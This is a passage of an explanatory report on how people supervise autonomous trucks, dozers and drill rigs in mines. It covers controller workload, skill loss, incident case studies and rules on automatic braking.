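Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. A controller with good situation awareness knows that a water cart has soaked a ramp, understands that trucks may lose grip there, and predicts which trucks will reach it in the next few minutes.

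In a driverless-truck mine, several people each hold part of this knowledge. The water cart driver knows the ramp is wet and the controller knows which trucks are coming, but each may be unaware of what the other knows. Haight and Burgess-Limerick argue that moving control rooms to distant operations centres makes this problem worse.

Their visits also suggest that remote operators lose their sense of physical limits. At one underground mine with an automated train, control room staff used the phrase "do a number 22" for trying to fill a 22nd wagon when the train had only 21. Inexperienced operators were more likely to make such errors, and the mine expected to lose knowledge of the underground equipment as its current staff retired.

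In 2026, Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas studied one Australian mine with automated underground loaders in *Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity*. They interviewed ten people, including five control room operators, and observed the work for three days. The operators worked out what was happening in the mine from screens and conversations. There were no audible alarms, and operators relied on the system to highlight every abnormal situation. They described different alerts and different points at which they would act.

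Handovers between shifts were short and inconsistent, although every operator had the information needed to give a good handover. Short handovers are worrying if it takes a quarter of an hour or more to understand what the process is doing. At Northparkes, where loaders keep working through the shift change, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found that automation left more time for handovers because production no longer depended on a quick changeover.

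The operators in Codoceo-Contreras and colleagues' study also felt isolated. The underground crew worked a different shift, and some operators had lost interest in the weekly meeting. Erik Lund's doctoral thesis includes a case study of an autonomous transport system in a Swedish mine. Luleå University of Technology's *Humans remain crucial in industrial automation* (2026) summarises his finding that operators become more central, but their work risks becoming more rule-bound and less social. Less conversation matters for safety as well as morale, because operators need other people to tell them what the screens don't show.

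### Too much work, or too little

Controllers in truck control rooms are more often overloaded than bored, so Bainbridge's warning about monotonous watching fits them rather badly. Pascoe's interviewee described looking after 25 trucks as constant and "relentless" work, and an experienced trainer told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that burn-out is common.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick also quote Chirgwin's observation that controllers often worked up to six hours, and sometimes an entire 12-hour shift, without even a toilet break. Often nobody was available to replace them. Several controllers who had worked in both kinds of mine had expected automation to make their work easier but found it harder. Their employers added to the work by requiring handwritten or typed reports of things the fleet software had already recorded.

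A controller whose average workload is manageable can still fall hours behind after one outage. Suppose each of 25 trucks needs three minutes of attention once every two hours, which adds up to 37.5 minutes of work an hour. If a network outage stops all 25 trucks at once and each needs three minutes, the controller has 75 minutes of work waiting. If ordinary stops continue at the old rate, only 22.5 minutes of each hour are free for the backlog, which would take over three hours to clear. Colleagues could help only if the outage had not stopped their trucks too.

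The evidence from underground loaders is more mixed. Codoceo-Contreras and colleagues found that operators disagreed about mental workload. One said it was very similar to manual driving. Another found it higher in the control room, especially because it was hard to concentrate after long periods of monitoring, and a third said that conditions underground put pressure on a driver. The second answer supports Bainbridge, and the researchers write that "some" operators reported greater demand during prolonged monitoring. But the study had only five operators and did not measure workload, so it can show only that this happens, not how often.

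Too many alarms can also make people stop paying attention. Operators of the loader system at Northparkes originally had to acknowledge every fault message that an engineer might want while setting up the equipment. According to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, operators grew so used to unimportant messages that at least one failed to react to a critical error. The mine then cut the number of alarms.

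### Skills that fade

The clearest example of skill loss comes from an underground mine that Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited, where people reported that automation had eroded manual drilling skills. The automated rigs could not handle all ground conditions, so operators still had to drill the most difficult ground manually, but with less practice than before. The supervisor in the control room also could not hear the changes in sound that reveal a cavity or a patch of clay.

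This matches Bainbridge's prediction, but the evidence is what people at the mine told the researchers. A stronger test would measure how well drillers performed before automation and again after a year or two of supervising. Haight and Burgess-Limerick do not report such measurements.

In *Underground automation's next era will keep people at the centre*, Schafrik (2026) expects underground mines to combine the consistency of machines with human judgment. That combination may be hard to sustain, as in the drilling example, because drillers acquire much of their judgment by drilling.

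Some mines have found ways to keep people in practice. At an automated longwall (an underground coal face where a machine shears coal along a wide wall), miners rotate between the surface control room and the work underground, so they keep their knowledge of the mine and get a break from screens. But rotation depends on underground jobs, and more automation will leave fewer of them. Mines with both manual and automated loaders, such as Kiirunavaara in Sweden, can train operators on the manual machines first. Northparkes has only automated loaders, so it will eventually have to train people who have never driven one from the cab.

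Truck controllers don't normally steer, so losing driving skill matters less for them than losing knowledge of the pit. A former driver may know that a particular corner stays slippery long after rain, which a controller hired straight into a remote centre would have to learn from somebody else.

### What effective intervention requires

A controller can prevent a truck from sliding on a wet ramp only if someone notices the water and the controller understands which trucks it endangers, has the authority to slow them, has enough time, and has a command that works. Even if each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

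The people who notice a problem may not be the ones who can stop the machine, as with the drill rig that strayed past a line of cones in Western Australia. Workers nearby can call the control room, but only if they recognise that something is wrong and can get through on the radio. A controller who is on one call with two more waiting may not hear the important one in time.

Understanding a warning takes longer than noticing it. "Truck 14 stopped" could mean dust, a rock, a failed sensor or a person on the road. If the screen doesn't show which, the controller has to call someone or look through the cameras, and may be tempted to restart the truck without checking because the last ten stops were for dust.

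A controller's authority depends on more than a job description. Chirgwin cites a 2010 paper by Ballantyne, which argues that a controller needs the status and skills of the most senior supervisor. Yet the controllers Chirgwin interviewed had to write reports justifying their actions during the shift. If controllers must justify every production stop but never a decision to let a doubtful situation continue, they will have a reason to wait. People can also intervene too much. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to stay through the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

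Many interventions are impossible because people can't act quickly enough. Suppose a controller takes 10 seconds to notice a message, 15 to work out which truck it concerns, and 5 to send a command. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 333 metres in those 30 seconds. The controller could stop a truck a kilometre from a flooded road, but could do nothing about one 50 metres from a pickup. Bainbridge concluded that failures lasting only seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She argued that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Manual shutdown is suitable when the process can safely wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening.

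Finally, the stop command has to reach the machine. The ISO 17757 standard requires remote stop systems and a visible indication of a machine's operating mode, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick. During three days at the loader mine, Codoceo-Contreras and colleagues saw frequent Wi-Fi dropouts that prevented operators from working consistently. A remote stop that depends on the same network may fail when the operator needs it, unless the machine stops automatically when it loses the signal. Stopping is also a simpler remedy for a truck than for a processing plant, where operators may have to keep part of the process running while they deal with the fault.

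### Can design, staffing and training restore control?

Many of these problems can be avoided without bringing back approval of each step. Human-systems integration is the practice of designing equipment, jobs and training together, from the first specification to daily operation. For mining, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues divide it into staffing, personnel (choosing suitable people), training, human factors engineering, safety, and health. In *Lessons for the safe implementation of automation in mining*, Burgess-Limerick and Haight recommend that mines require suppliers to include a plan for this work in their proposals, when the design is still fairly cheap to change.

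Northparkes is the best-documented example. Before the mine introduced its current loaders, representatives of everyone affected spent three days mapping how automation would change each task. The supplier kept experts on site to respond to the operators' requests. Operators couldn't tell, for example, when a loader's wheels were spinning, so the designers added a sensor and made the wheels change colour on the screen. Crews also chose how many loaders each person would run. An operator could control four, but crews found that too tiring and settled on three.

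Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that the mine's daily tonnes rose by 23%. This is weak evidence for the design process, because they attribute the increase to benefits such as working through shift changes and blasting, which a badly designed system might also have allowed. They also chose to study a success, and one of them was the mine's automation project manager. The evidence for particular fixes is better, because the operators had identified the problems and the changes dealt with them directly. But nobody compared Northparkes with a similar mine that had left its operators out of the design process.

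Dudley (2014), whose work Haight and Burgess-Limerick summarise, tested interface design more directly. Operators of remotely controlled bulldozers performed a standard pushing task with different combinations of pictures, sound and motion. Picture quality affected performance most, and reproducing the dozer's motion added no benefit. Operators still took longer than they did in the cab. Better displays therefore restored some of the performance lost by moving operators out of the cab, though the trial covered remote driving and not the supervision of several autonomous machines.

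Other mines have done less well. At one underground mine, operators thought a new control interface was worse than the old one and said its designers had ignored their feedback. Staff in truck control rooms could send suggestions to the supplier but expected to wait a long time for changes.

Better staffing would address the missed breaks directly. If four controllers share 100 trucks and one takes a break, the other three have about 33 trucks each. With an hour of breaks per person, they would do this for four hours of every 12-hour shift. A fifth controller could cover those hours and spend the other eight on map work or training. This costs one more salary per shift, and mines are already struggling to recruit controllers. But leaving the job understaffed makes the shortage worse, because tired controllers quit and the rest have less time for training.

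A mine in Chile interviewed more than 200 employees for jobs with its driverless trucks and accepted 80. They practised on simulators, earned certification levels based on their simulator hours, and learned to recognise trouble early enough to stop the operation. The mine also assessed how much candidates trusted autonomous systems. People who distrust the trucks may use them badly, but those who trust them most may be slower to question them. Testing whether candidates can spot a wrong assignment would be more useful.

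The best argument for giving operators more freedom is that they often fix problems that designers missed. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human factors specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though few of their solutions would work without it. At Northparkes, dust on the cameras and scanners kept making the automation fail. While the designers considered cleaning mechanisms, the crews found a way to dump water on the sensors. A strict procedure would have required them to report the fault and wait. Improvised fixes can create new risks, so a mine still needs someone to check them.

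Operators can practise the skills they no longer use when supervising. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or using simulators if that was impractical. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended teaching general strategies and giving trainees rare problems that only the instructor knows about. Haight and Burgess-Limerick's 2023 report still lists the design and evaluation of such training among the subjects that mining researchers need to study.

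## What has gone wrong with autonomous equipment in mines?

Most of the public evidence about accidents with autonomous mining equipment comes from Australia. Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for detailed incident records around the world and found them only there. Western Australia's mine safety regulator has published enough about two incidents to show roughly who or what decided each step. In one, a driverless truck hit a water cart, and in the other, two stopped trucks drove off just as people were about to climb aboard.

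### A junction that existed only in the software

The first case happened at BHP's Jimblebar iron-ore mine on 16 August 2014, during a night shift. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop to get into position under an excavator's bucket. As described earlier, staff had released this loop in the control system without marking the junction on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver realised where the truck was going and tried to avoid it, but the two collided. The driver suffered minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged.

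A person had therefore chosen where the truck should go. The software drove it along the loop and had to decide when to brake. The truck was travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour and detected the cart in its path too late to prevent the collision. By the earlier estimate for a dry, level road, a truck at that speed needs 36 metres and about 5.4 seconds to stop. A cart approaching at the same speed would cover 60 metres in that time, so to avoid a collision the truck would have to respond while the two were still 96 metres apart. WorkSafe WA does not give the cart's speed or its distance when the truck detected it.

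The water cart driver could not see the loop on the ground. A screen in the cab showed the paths of driverless trucks, but the driver was not fully aware of this one. WorkSafe WA does not say whether the driver misread the screen, missed it, or was watching the road. It also does not say whether the control room operator knew the cart was nearby.

Requiring approval for the individual move would probably not have prevented this collision, because the operator who had given the instruction would have been asked to confirm it, using a map on which the loop looked like any other road. WorkSafe WA lists inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads as a contributory cause. A check at that stage would have been more useful, because it would have covered every truck that used the loop. Someone could have kept the loop out of use until a colleague had marked the junction and told the drivers.

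### Two stopped trucks that drove off

The second case began on 29 December 2019, when a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed. Two driverless trucks stopped, and the mine sent two operators to drive them away manually. According to *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) from DMIRS, the state department that then regulated mine safety, the staff had misunderstood why the trucks were standing still, and each step they took to help made a restart more likely.

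| Step | What staff believed | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The trucks stop | The trucks have lost contact | Manned vehicles nearby have lost contact, and the software is holding the trucks clear of them |
| Staff switch off the manned vehicles' systems | The trucks cannot resume, so this is safe | Each vehicle switched off removes a reason for the trucks to stay stopped |
| Staff switch off the last one | The trucks will wait for their drivers | The trucks return to their last command |

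The software kept a "safety bubble" around each manned vehicle that had lost contact. While a bubble blocked their way, the trucks were in exception mode, which meant they were braked but could drive off once it cleared. The last bubble disappeared while the operators were moving to board the trucks. Both trucks sounded their horns twice and moved forward. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other stepped out of the way as the second truck drove past.

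People had given the earlier command and removed the bubbles, but no one ordered the trucks to move at that moment. The software decided that the way was clear, and it could not detect that someone was about to board. The operators did not notice the lights showing the trucks' mode. DMIRS suggests that earlier network trouble may have made staff less alert to the danger.

Requiring approval before the trucks restarted would probably have helped here. A request from a truck that supposedly had no connection would have strongly suggested that the staff were wrong about the fault. Restarts after a network failure are also much rarer than ordinary assignments, so approving them would take little time. But if an outage stopped the whole fleet, a controller might approve the requests without checking whether anyone was standing beside each truck.

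Suspending a truck before anyone approaches is a better safeguard than relying on the controller to know where people are. DMIRS, Western Australia's mine safety regulator at the time, told mines to define the states in which a truck is safe to approach and make sure people in the field can recognise them. It also told mines to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control, so that nobody would need to board them.

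### Sixty-one incidents

Haight and Burgess-Limerick found both cases in a Western Australian database of short incident summaries covering January 2010 to May 2021. The database contained 61 incidents with automated mining equipment, 53 involving haul trucks and eight involving drill rigs. The table gives their counts for trucks and lists the remainder under "Other".

| What happened to the truck | Incidents |
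|---|---|
| A manned vehicle entered its permitted path | 18, including 7 collisions |
| It lost traction on a wet road | 10 |
| A mechanical or electrical part failed | 10 |
| Other | 15 |

Some of the remaining incidents had little to do with autonomy. In three, a person was driving the truck manually. In another, lightning struck an empty truck on a ramp and one of its tyres exploded. Haight and Burgess-Limerick argue that automation may have prevented a serious accident there, since a manual truck would have had a driver in the cab.

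A few incidents arose from switching between manual and automatic control. In one, a "check driver" riding in a truck to calibrate it seems to have put it into manual mode by accident, and 15 seconds later the truck mounted a windrow, a low bank of earth. In another, a worker drove a truck a short distance and parked it, and it then rolled into a light vehicle. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest that lost driving skill may have contributed, but one brief summary isn't enough to establish that.

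Of the eight drill rig incidents, two involved smoke or fire, and six happened while a rig was moving between holes. One rig hit a parked light vehicle, which its obstacle detection should have prevented.

The review's US data gave a very different result. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 injury and near-miss records from 2010 to 2020 and found 76 that mentioned automation, none involving automated mining equipment. In typical cases, the control box of an automatic door struck a worker, or someone didn't know which mode a machine was in. This is poor evidence that autonomous trucks are safe in the United States, because the researchers do not report how many were working there.

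### Manned vehicles in the wrong place

In the largest group of truck incidents, the driver of a manned vehicle often had the relevant information on a screen but did not use it correctly. In 2016 a water cart driver saw an approaching truck on the display and judged there was room to turn. The truck braked, its wheels locked, and the vehicles touched. In 2019 a lighting tower shone into the windscreen of another water cart, so the driver checked the display instead. The driver misread the truck's position and stopped three metres from the truck.

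The screen can also distract drivers. In one near miss, a light vehicle and a truck stopped about four metres apart after the light vehicle's driver had been looking at a screen between the front seats. The junction, which staff were rebuilding, also did not comply with the mine's traffic plan.

One driver seems to have trusted an autonomous truck too much. In January 2018 a light vehicle crossed a junction less than ten metres in front of the truck, which had braked for it. The driver did not stop or report the incident. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think the driver probably saw the truck and relied on it to stop. They add that the same behaviour on a slippery road could plausibly kill someone.

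Bulldozers that tidy the ground around an excavator had the most incidents in a study of the Jimblebar mine by Pascoe and colleagues, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick summarise. The software can move a truck's lane from one side of the excavator to the other. A dozer operator who is watching the blade may not notice that the lane now runs through the work area.

On 27 May 2019, a trainee under instruction at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales was supervising three semi-autonomous dozers from a remote station. The dozers pushed material along strips of ground called slots, and a manned excavator was cleaning up behind them. The excavator's operator thought that staff had moved all the dozers elsewhere during his break, according to the Newcastle Herald's *Reversing unmanned dozer and blind manned excavator in Wilpinjong coal mine crash*. As one dozer reversed to start its next push,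 the excavator moved past the end of a windrow into the dozer's slot, and the two machines collided.

The dozer hit the excavator and pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways. It kept reversing toward its programmed coordinates and hit the excavator several more times. It stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact, when its software registered that the tracks had been slipping for five seconds. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and excavator* reports that the excavator operator was unhurt but needed help to get out because the ladder was damaged. He could not stop the dozer himself, and radio traffic kept him from contacting the control station after the crash.

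The trainee had been watching a second dozer and had just switched to a third to find a fault. Small camera views of the first dozer remained at the side of the screen. Requiring approval of each pass might not have helped, because the dozer was already reversing when the excavator entered the slot. The mine needed a way to stop a move in progress, but no collision-avoidance system was operating. The main protection was a rule that manned machines should stay out of active slots.

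Peabody, the mine's owner, later added the missing equipment. Mining Monthly's *Wilpinjong introduces measures after semi-autonomous equipment collision* describes an alarm that sounds when a dozer comes close to an excavator and an automatic stop if the dozer comes closer. Peabody also gave excavator operators a control in the cab that stops all the semi-autonomous dozers.

Regulators still treat collisions between autonomous and manned equipment as a serious risk. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) announces inspections aimed at these collisions. Inspectors will look at five controls, including mine layout, separation of people from vehicles, and proximity detection.

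### Wet roads

On 16 March 2019, two driverless trucks collided in heavy rain at Jimblebar, a month after one driverless truck had reversed into another at Christmas Creek. An empty truck lost traction, left its lane and entered the path of a loaded one. The trucks were travelling at only 14 and 27 kilometres an hour, according to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*. Nobody was working nearby. The state's code of practice gave only general advice to suspend work "during adverse weather", so each mine had to decide how much rain justified stopping.

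Most of the slides in the database involved no second vehicle, but some were severe. In May 2018 a truck on a waste ramp slid from a wet surface onto a dry one, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its side. Another lost traction on a freshly watered road near an excavator. It kept to its lane for about 45 metres, then braked hard, slid another 20 metres and stopped about four metres outside the lane.

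Trucks with drivers slide too, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick note that nobody knows whether driverless ones lose traction more often. Pascoe and colleagues found that the causes differed. Drivers at Jimblebar could see the rain, slow down and warn each other by radio. The driverless trucks relied on traction controls and on people to set lower speed limits. Some driverless trucks also slid out of their lanes after braking for objects that appeared suddenly, including harmless ones such as tumbleweed.

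Loss of traction on wet roads accounted for 27% of the driverless-truck incidents at Jimblebar and 19% (10 of the 53) in the state database. The mine also recorded kinds of incident that it did not have to report, so some slides may never have reached the regulator.

### What happens when the signal fails or comes back?

Several incidents have happened after a truck lost its signal and stopped, which is supposed to be a safe state. On 11 February 2019, a reversing truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine stopped when its connection failed. When the connection returned, the truck's lidar detected a parked truck behind it. The truck stayed where it was at first, then reversed into the parked truck.

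Fortescue's chief executive said the collision "was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system". Haight and Burgess-Limerick argue that there was clearly some kind of error involving communication between the truck and the control room. Their reading is more convincing, because a truck that has detected an obstacle should not drive into it. But the published account doesn't show whether the error lay in the truck's software, the message the truck received, or the way the two interacted.

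An incident at BHP's Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, which Mining Monthly covered in January 2024, also followed a lost connection. The industry blog Open Autonomy reports that the operator of a manned excavator put the bucket on the ground and left the cab after communications failed. When communications returned, a driverless truck began to reverse towards the excavator. The operator hurried back but could not swing the boom away in time to avoid a collision. Open Autonomy blames neither the technology nor the operator. As in the boarding incident, a person treated a stopped truck as parked when it was only waiting, and requiring approval before the truck restarted might have prevented the collision.

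Recovering a driverless truck manually can be dangerous too. In October 2018 one stopped on a ramp in Western Australia, and staff opened a single lane for other trucks to pass it. A worker then boarded the stopped truck, started it and drove it up the ramp, into the path of a passing truck. The restarted truck took some time to begin broadcasting its position, and nothing in the cab warned the driver of the delay. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, every component worked as intended.

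In the latest case, on 12 November 2026, a driverless Caterpillar truck at Chile's Centinela copper mine left the road and went over a drop after an interruption in communications, according to Diario El Zonda's *Un camión sin conductor cayó en una mina de Antofagasta*. Nobody was injured. The mining regulator, Sernageomin, confirmed the event, but investigators had not established whether the interruption caused the fall.

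Diario Huarpe's *Camión autónomo cayó en una mina de Chile tras perder señal* reports that the remote operator could no longer steer the truck or apply its emergency brakes, which fits a remote-controlled truck better than an autonomous one. The Jimblebar study suggests another possibility. Trucks there stopped immediately when they lost the network, and these sudden stops often took them out of their lanes. Nobody has shown that this happened at Centinela.

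### What public reports leave out

For some incidents, the public has little more than the first announcement. In May 2024 a driverless Rio Tinto train hit stationary wagons loaded with iron ore about 80 kilometres from Karratha, Western Australia. The collision affected 22 wagons and three locomotives but hurt nobody, according to Creamer Media's *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia*. Rio Tinto said it was investigating. Readers can't judge the software's part without knowing whether it had a record of the wagons on that track and who had cleared the train to proceed.

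Companies and workers may also disagree about the basic facts. In August 2025 a union at BHP's Escondida mine said that a driverless truck had hit a shovel on 25 August and another had overturned the week before. BHP replied that one of the incidents had happened in March and that the shovel collision had put nobody in danger (Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues, *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*). The company said it had "totally eliminated" people's exposure while material was being moved, but the union's leader, Patricio Tapia, objected that workers still maintain roads in the area. The union often criticises BHP, and BHP has reasons to defend the trucks, so a regulator's account would be more useful than either statement.

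None of the autonomous-equipment incidents described above killed anyone. A BHP worker died at Escondida on 23 September 2026 while doing maintenance on a shovel, according to the union's account in El Dínamo's *Accidente fatal en Minera Escondida* (2026). Escondida uses driverless trucks, but neither BHP nor the union linked the death to them, and the authorities had only begun their investigation, so this evidence does not justify counting it as an accident with autonomous equipment.

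Even official summaries often end with "an investigation was commenced". After the drill rig hit the parked vehicle, the mine took the other autonomous rigs out of service and tested their hazard detection, but the summary does not explain why detection had failed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no such explanation in most cases where a drill rig touched another vehicle. Neither of the two longer Western Australian reports names the mine or the truck's manufacturer, or specifies whether the truck used a learned model to detect obstacles, so an engineer at another mine could not tell whether its trucks had the same weakness.

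Lessons from incidents can also be slow to spread. DMIRS released its report on the boarding incident almost 17 months after it happened. In Mining Monthly's *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, a spokesman for the Western Australian regulator, asked about Goonyella, said that it did not have enough information to reach any conclusions.

The records also make it hard to compare software that acts with software that recommends. If a driverless truck takes a flooded road, the mine may report an incident with autonomous equipment. If a driver takes the same road because software recommended it, the mine may record only the driver and the flood, and a search for autonomous equipment would miss the case. The search would also miss a bad dispatch decision that wasted an hour without endangering anyone.

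### Five groups of causes

Burgess-Limerick and Haight list 16 ways in which automation can lead to harm, from wrong inputs to overwork. The incidents fit into five broader groups, although many belong in more than one. The exceptions are ten truck incidents in the state database in which a mechanical or electrical part failed.

| Cause | Examples | Would approval of the move have helped? |
|---|---|---|
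| Map that did not match the ground | Water cart at Jimblebar; drill rig that crossed a line of cones | Probably not, if the approver relied on the same map |
| Unsafe recovery work | Boarding incident; truck restarted on a ramp; Goonyella | Probably, where software restarted the truck |
| Road conditions | Jimblebar collision in the rain; truck that rolled over | Only if the approver knew about the road |
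| Misunderstanding between people and the system | Wilpinjong; drivers who misread their screens | Seldom, because the danger often arose after the move began |
| Software fault | Possibly Christmas Creek | Unclear without a published cause |

The last group looks small partly because investigators often define a fault narrowly. Engineers who studied the slide on the overwatered ramp concluded that the truck had "operated as designed". The same could be true of the trucks that drove off while people were boarding. In both cases, the program may have had no coding errors, but its designers had not planned for a wet ramp or a person on the ladder.

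If investigators find a coding error, the supplier can correct it, but if the software followed its design, the mine may conclude that its staff need more training, even when a design change would protect people better. The dozer at Wilpinjong was following its program when it repeatedly hit an excavator, and Peabody changed the equipment as well as the procedures.

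## Does letting machines act make mines safer?

After the collision at Wilpinjong, Peabody added a proximity alarm and an automatic stop. The same sensors can trigger either one, and the only difference is whether a person has to respond. Collision avoidance is therefore the closest thing mining has to a direct comparison between software that recommends and software that acts. Driverless haulage is harder to judge because a mine that removes its drivers usually changes its roads and traffic rules too.

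### How haul trucks kill people

Haul-truck accidents kill people both inside and outside the truck. US government researchers analysed 91 haul-truck deaths from 2005 to 2018, about 6.5 a year, and found that in most of the accidents the truck hit its surroundings rather than another vehicle. In an earlier analysis of 152 deaths, 42% involved a loss of control, for example when the driver was speeding, became drowsy or reversed over a drop.

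People outside the truck risk being hit by it. Burgess-Limerick's *Human-systems integration for preventing vehicle interaction fatalities* lists 34 deaths in truck collisions at surface mines since 1990. In 11 of them, a truck drove over a light vehicle parked nearby. Another six involved a light vehicle waiting at a junction, and seven involved one moving through a junction. Burgess-Limerick attributes these 24 deaths to a loss of situation awareness.

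Taking the driver out of the cab protects the driver equally well whether the truck is remote-controlled or autonomous. A person in a pickup parked nearby still depends on someone or something noticing the pickup before the truck moves.

Deaths are too rare to show whether one mine has become safer. Western Australia, a major mining state, had five fatal haul-truck incidents between 2000 and 2012 (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022, *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*). Researchers studying a single mine have to count injuries, collisions and near misses instead, and these counts depend much more on what staff choose to report.

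### Warning the driver or applying the brakes

The Earth Moving Equipment Safety Round Table (EMESRT), an industry body, sorts safety measures for mine vehicles into nine levels, which are separate from the ten levels of automation described earlier. Open Autonomy explains that levels 1 to 6 cover basics such as site design, keeping vehicles apart and making sure operators are qualified. Levels 7 to 9 concern the moments before a collision.

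| EMESRT level | What the equipment does | If the driver does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Shows the driver what is nearby, with cameras, mirrors or displays | Nothing happens |
| 8 | Warns the driver, for example when the truck gets too close to something | Nothing happens |
| 9 | Slows or brakes the vehicle | The vehicle slows or stops |

Levels 7 and 8 are decision support, while level 9 is autonomous decision-making, even with a driver in the seat.

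Automatic braking can start sooner than a driver responding to an alarm. Suppose a truck is travelling at 20 kilometres an hour and slows by 2.5 metres per second every second once the brakes take hold. A driver who needs two seconds to react to an alarm will stop in about 17 metres. Software that reacts in half a second will stop the truck in about 9. To be useful, the alarm must sound at least 8 metres before the point where the software would need to brake. Many vehicles and people come within 17 metres of a truck without any danger, so an alarm that gives the driver enough time will sound more often when nothing is wrong.

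### Two laws that require machines to act

South Africa requires both a warning and automatic braking on many trackless mobile machines (vehicles that don't run on rails). Under regulation 8.10, an electric or battery-powered machine must detect any pedestrian nearby and warn both the pedestrian and the operator. If neither acts, the machine must slow to a safe speed and then brake "without human intervention". Shovels, bucket-wheel excavators and overburden drills are exempt. Similar requirements apply to diesel machines underground.

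The diesel requirements took effect on 21 December 2022 with no transition period, according to Mondaq (2023). Most mines did not comply then and had to apply for exemptions with detailed timelines, as Mining Focus Africa's *South Africa’s DMRE puts Level 9 vehicle intervention for collision avoidance* reports. Mining Weekly's *Trackless mobile machinery is mining's new burning issue, ENSafrica safety webinar hears* (2023) reports that the law came in as South African mines recorded 17 deaths involving trackless machines. A fair test of automatic braking would compare deaths before and after each mine fitted the equipment, rather than before and after the law took effect, because many machines still lacked it after that date.

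The US rule is narrower. It covers continuous mining machines, which cut coal underground with a rotating drum, except those that cut the full width of a tunnel at once. Miners often work beside these machines in cramped, dark spaces. The US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) reviewed accidents from 1984 to 2013 and found that proximity detection could have prevented 34 deaths and about 238 injuries around these machines. MSHA's *Proximity Detection Systems for Continuous Mining Machines in Underground Coal Mines* (2015) argues that training alone had not stopped the deaths.

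Each miner on the working section wears a device that the machine can detect. As the machine approaches, the device gives an audible and a visible warning, and a light on the machine warns everyone else. If the miner stays too close, the system stops the machine before it touches the miner, so that it can't drive or swing its conveyor. These movements can't resume while anyone is in the stop zone. The system must also prevent the machine from moving if a part mounted on it isn't working properly.

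MSHA does not require the system to give a warning or stop the machine while it is cutting. An automatic stop during cutting could make miners less safe by forcing the operator to stand farther away, possibly in the path of the shuttle cars that carry off the coal. The machine also moves more slowly when it cuts, and all 34 deaths had occurred while it was moving to a new place or repositioning.

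MSHA (2015) projected that the rule would prevent 9 deaths and 49 injuries in ten years. The 34 earlier deaths amount to about 11 a decade, so MSHA assumed that the system would work most of the time. The ten years have passed, but there seems to be no public evaluation comparing the projection with what happened. A fall in deaths would also be hard to attribute to automatic stopping, because the same rule requires warnings and 425 of about 863 machines already had some form of proximity detection when MSHA adopted the rule.

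### Missed people and needless stops

A collision-avoidance system can miss a person in danger or react when nobody is in danger. Making it more sensitive usually reduces the first error and increases the second. To compare warning with braking, researchers would need to measure both errors and record what happened next.

Few safety figures have been published for either kind of software. When MSHA proposed its rule, one commenter objected that no system had proved reliable enough to serve as a safety device underground. MSHA replied that the four approved systems had performed effectively in its own tests and demonstrations. Years later, US government researchers were still investigating how to validate detection by similar systems on surface haul trucks.

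None of the four systems could detect a miner who wasn't wearing the device, so MSHA required everyone on the section to wear one. On one system, the warning and stop zones sometimes grew when two or more miners were near the machine, so it would have reacted too early. MSHA did not regard this as a failure, because the machine still stopped before contact. But the crew may lose confidence in a machine that keeps stopping for no visible reason.

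The research agency NIOSH told MSHA that future systems could track each worker's position and block only the dangerous movement. If a miner stood to the left of the machine, the system would stop it from swinging left but not right. This would reduce needless stops and let the operator stand where other hazards were lowest.

When a system only warns, false alarms take up the driver's attention. Burgess-Limerick observed frequent nuisance alarms from collision-awareness systems at mines. These competed with sounds from dispatch software, speed alarms and the radio, and nothing told the driver which alarm mattered most. He recommends removing unnecessary sounds and following an urgent alarm with a spoken instruction.

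Suppose a driver works 180 shifts a year and hears 20 false warnings a shift, or 3,600 a year. If the driver meets one real danger in that time, he or she may well have learned to ignore the warnings by then. Automatic braking would not depend on the driver's attention, but it might stop the truck 3,600 times to prevent one collision. Some of those stops could cause accidents on a wet road.

The best argument for automatic braking is that it still works when the driver is asleep, distracted or tired of alarms. The size of the benefit is unknown without figures for how often the system works and how often it stops a truck needlessly. Dust stopped Caterpillar's driverless trucks nearly 200 times a day before the company improved its software, which shows that needless stops can be very common, but this may not apply to braking systems on trucks with drivers.

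### What happened to the incident rate at Jimblebar?

A driverless truck has no driver to warn, and it brakes as part of ordinary driving. Evidence about these trucks therefore compares a human driver with a whole automated system, not a warning with an automatic stop.

The best-known study, by Pascoe and colleagues, covers BHP's Jimblebar mine as it changed from manned to driverless trucks. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite it as evidence that the mine's truck incident rate fell by more than 90%. Pascoe and colleagues searched the company's incident database for financial years 2014 to 2018. At first they looked only at health and safety records, but incidents they knew about were missing. Staff had filed many driverless-truck incidents under financial impact, so the researchers widened the search. They read 1,223 records and identified 998 truck incidents, 566 with manual trucks and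 432 with driverless ones.

The incident rate is the number of incidents per million hours the trucks drove. For all trucks together, it was 589 in 2014, 858 in 2015, 724 in 2016, 540 in 2017 and 51 in 2018. The rate fell 91% over the whole period, but by 2017 it had fallen only 8%.

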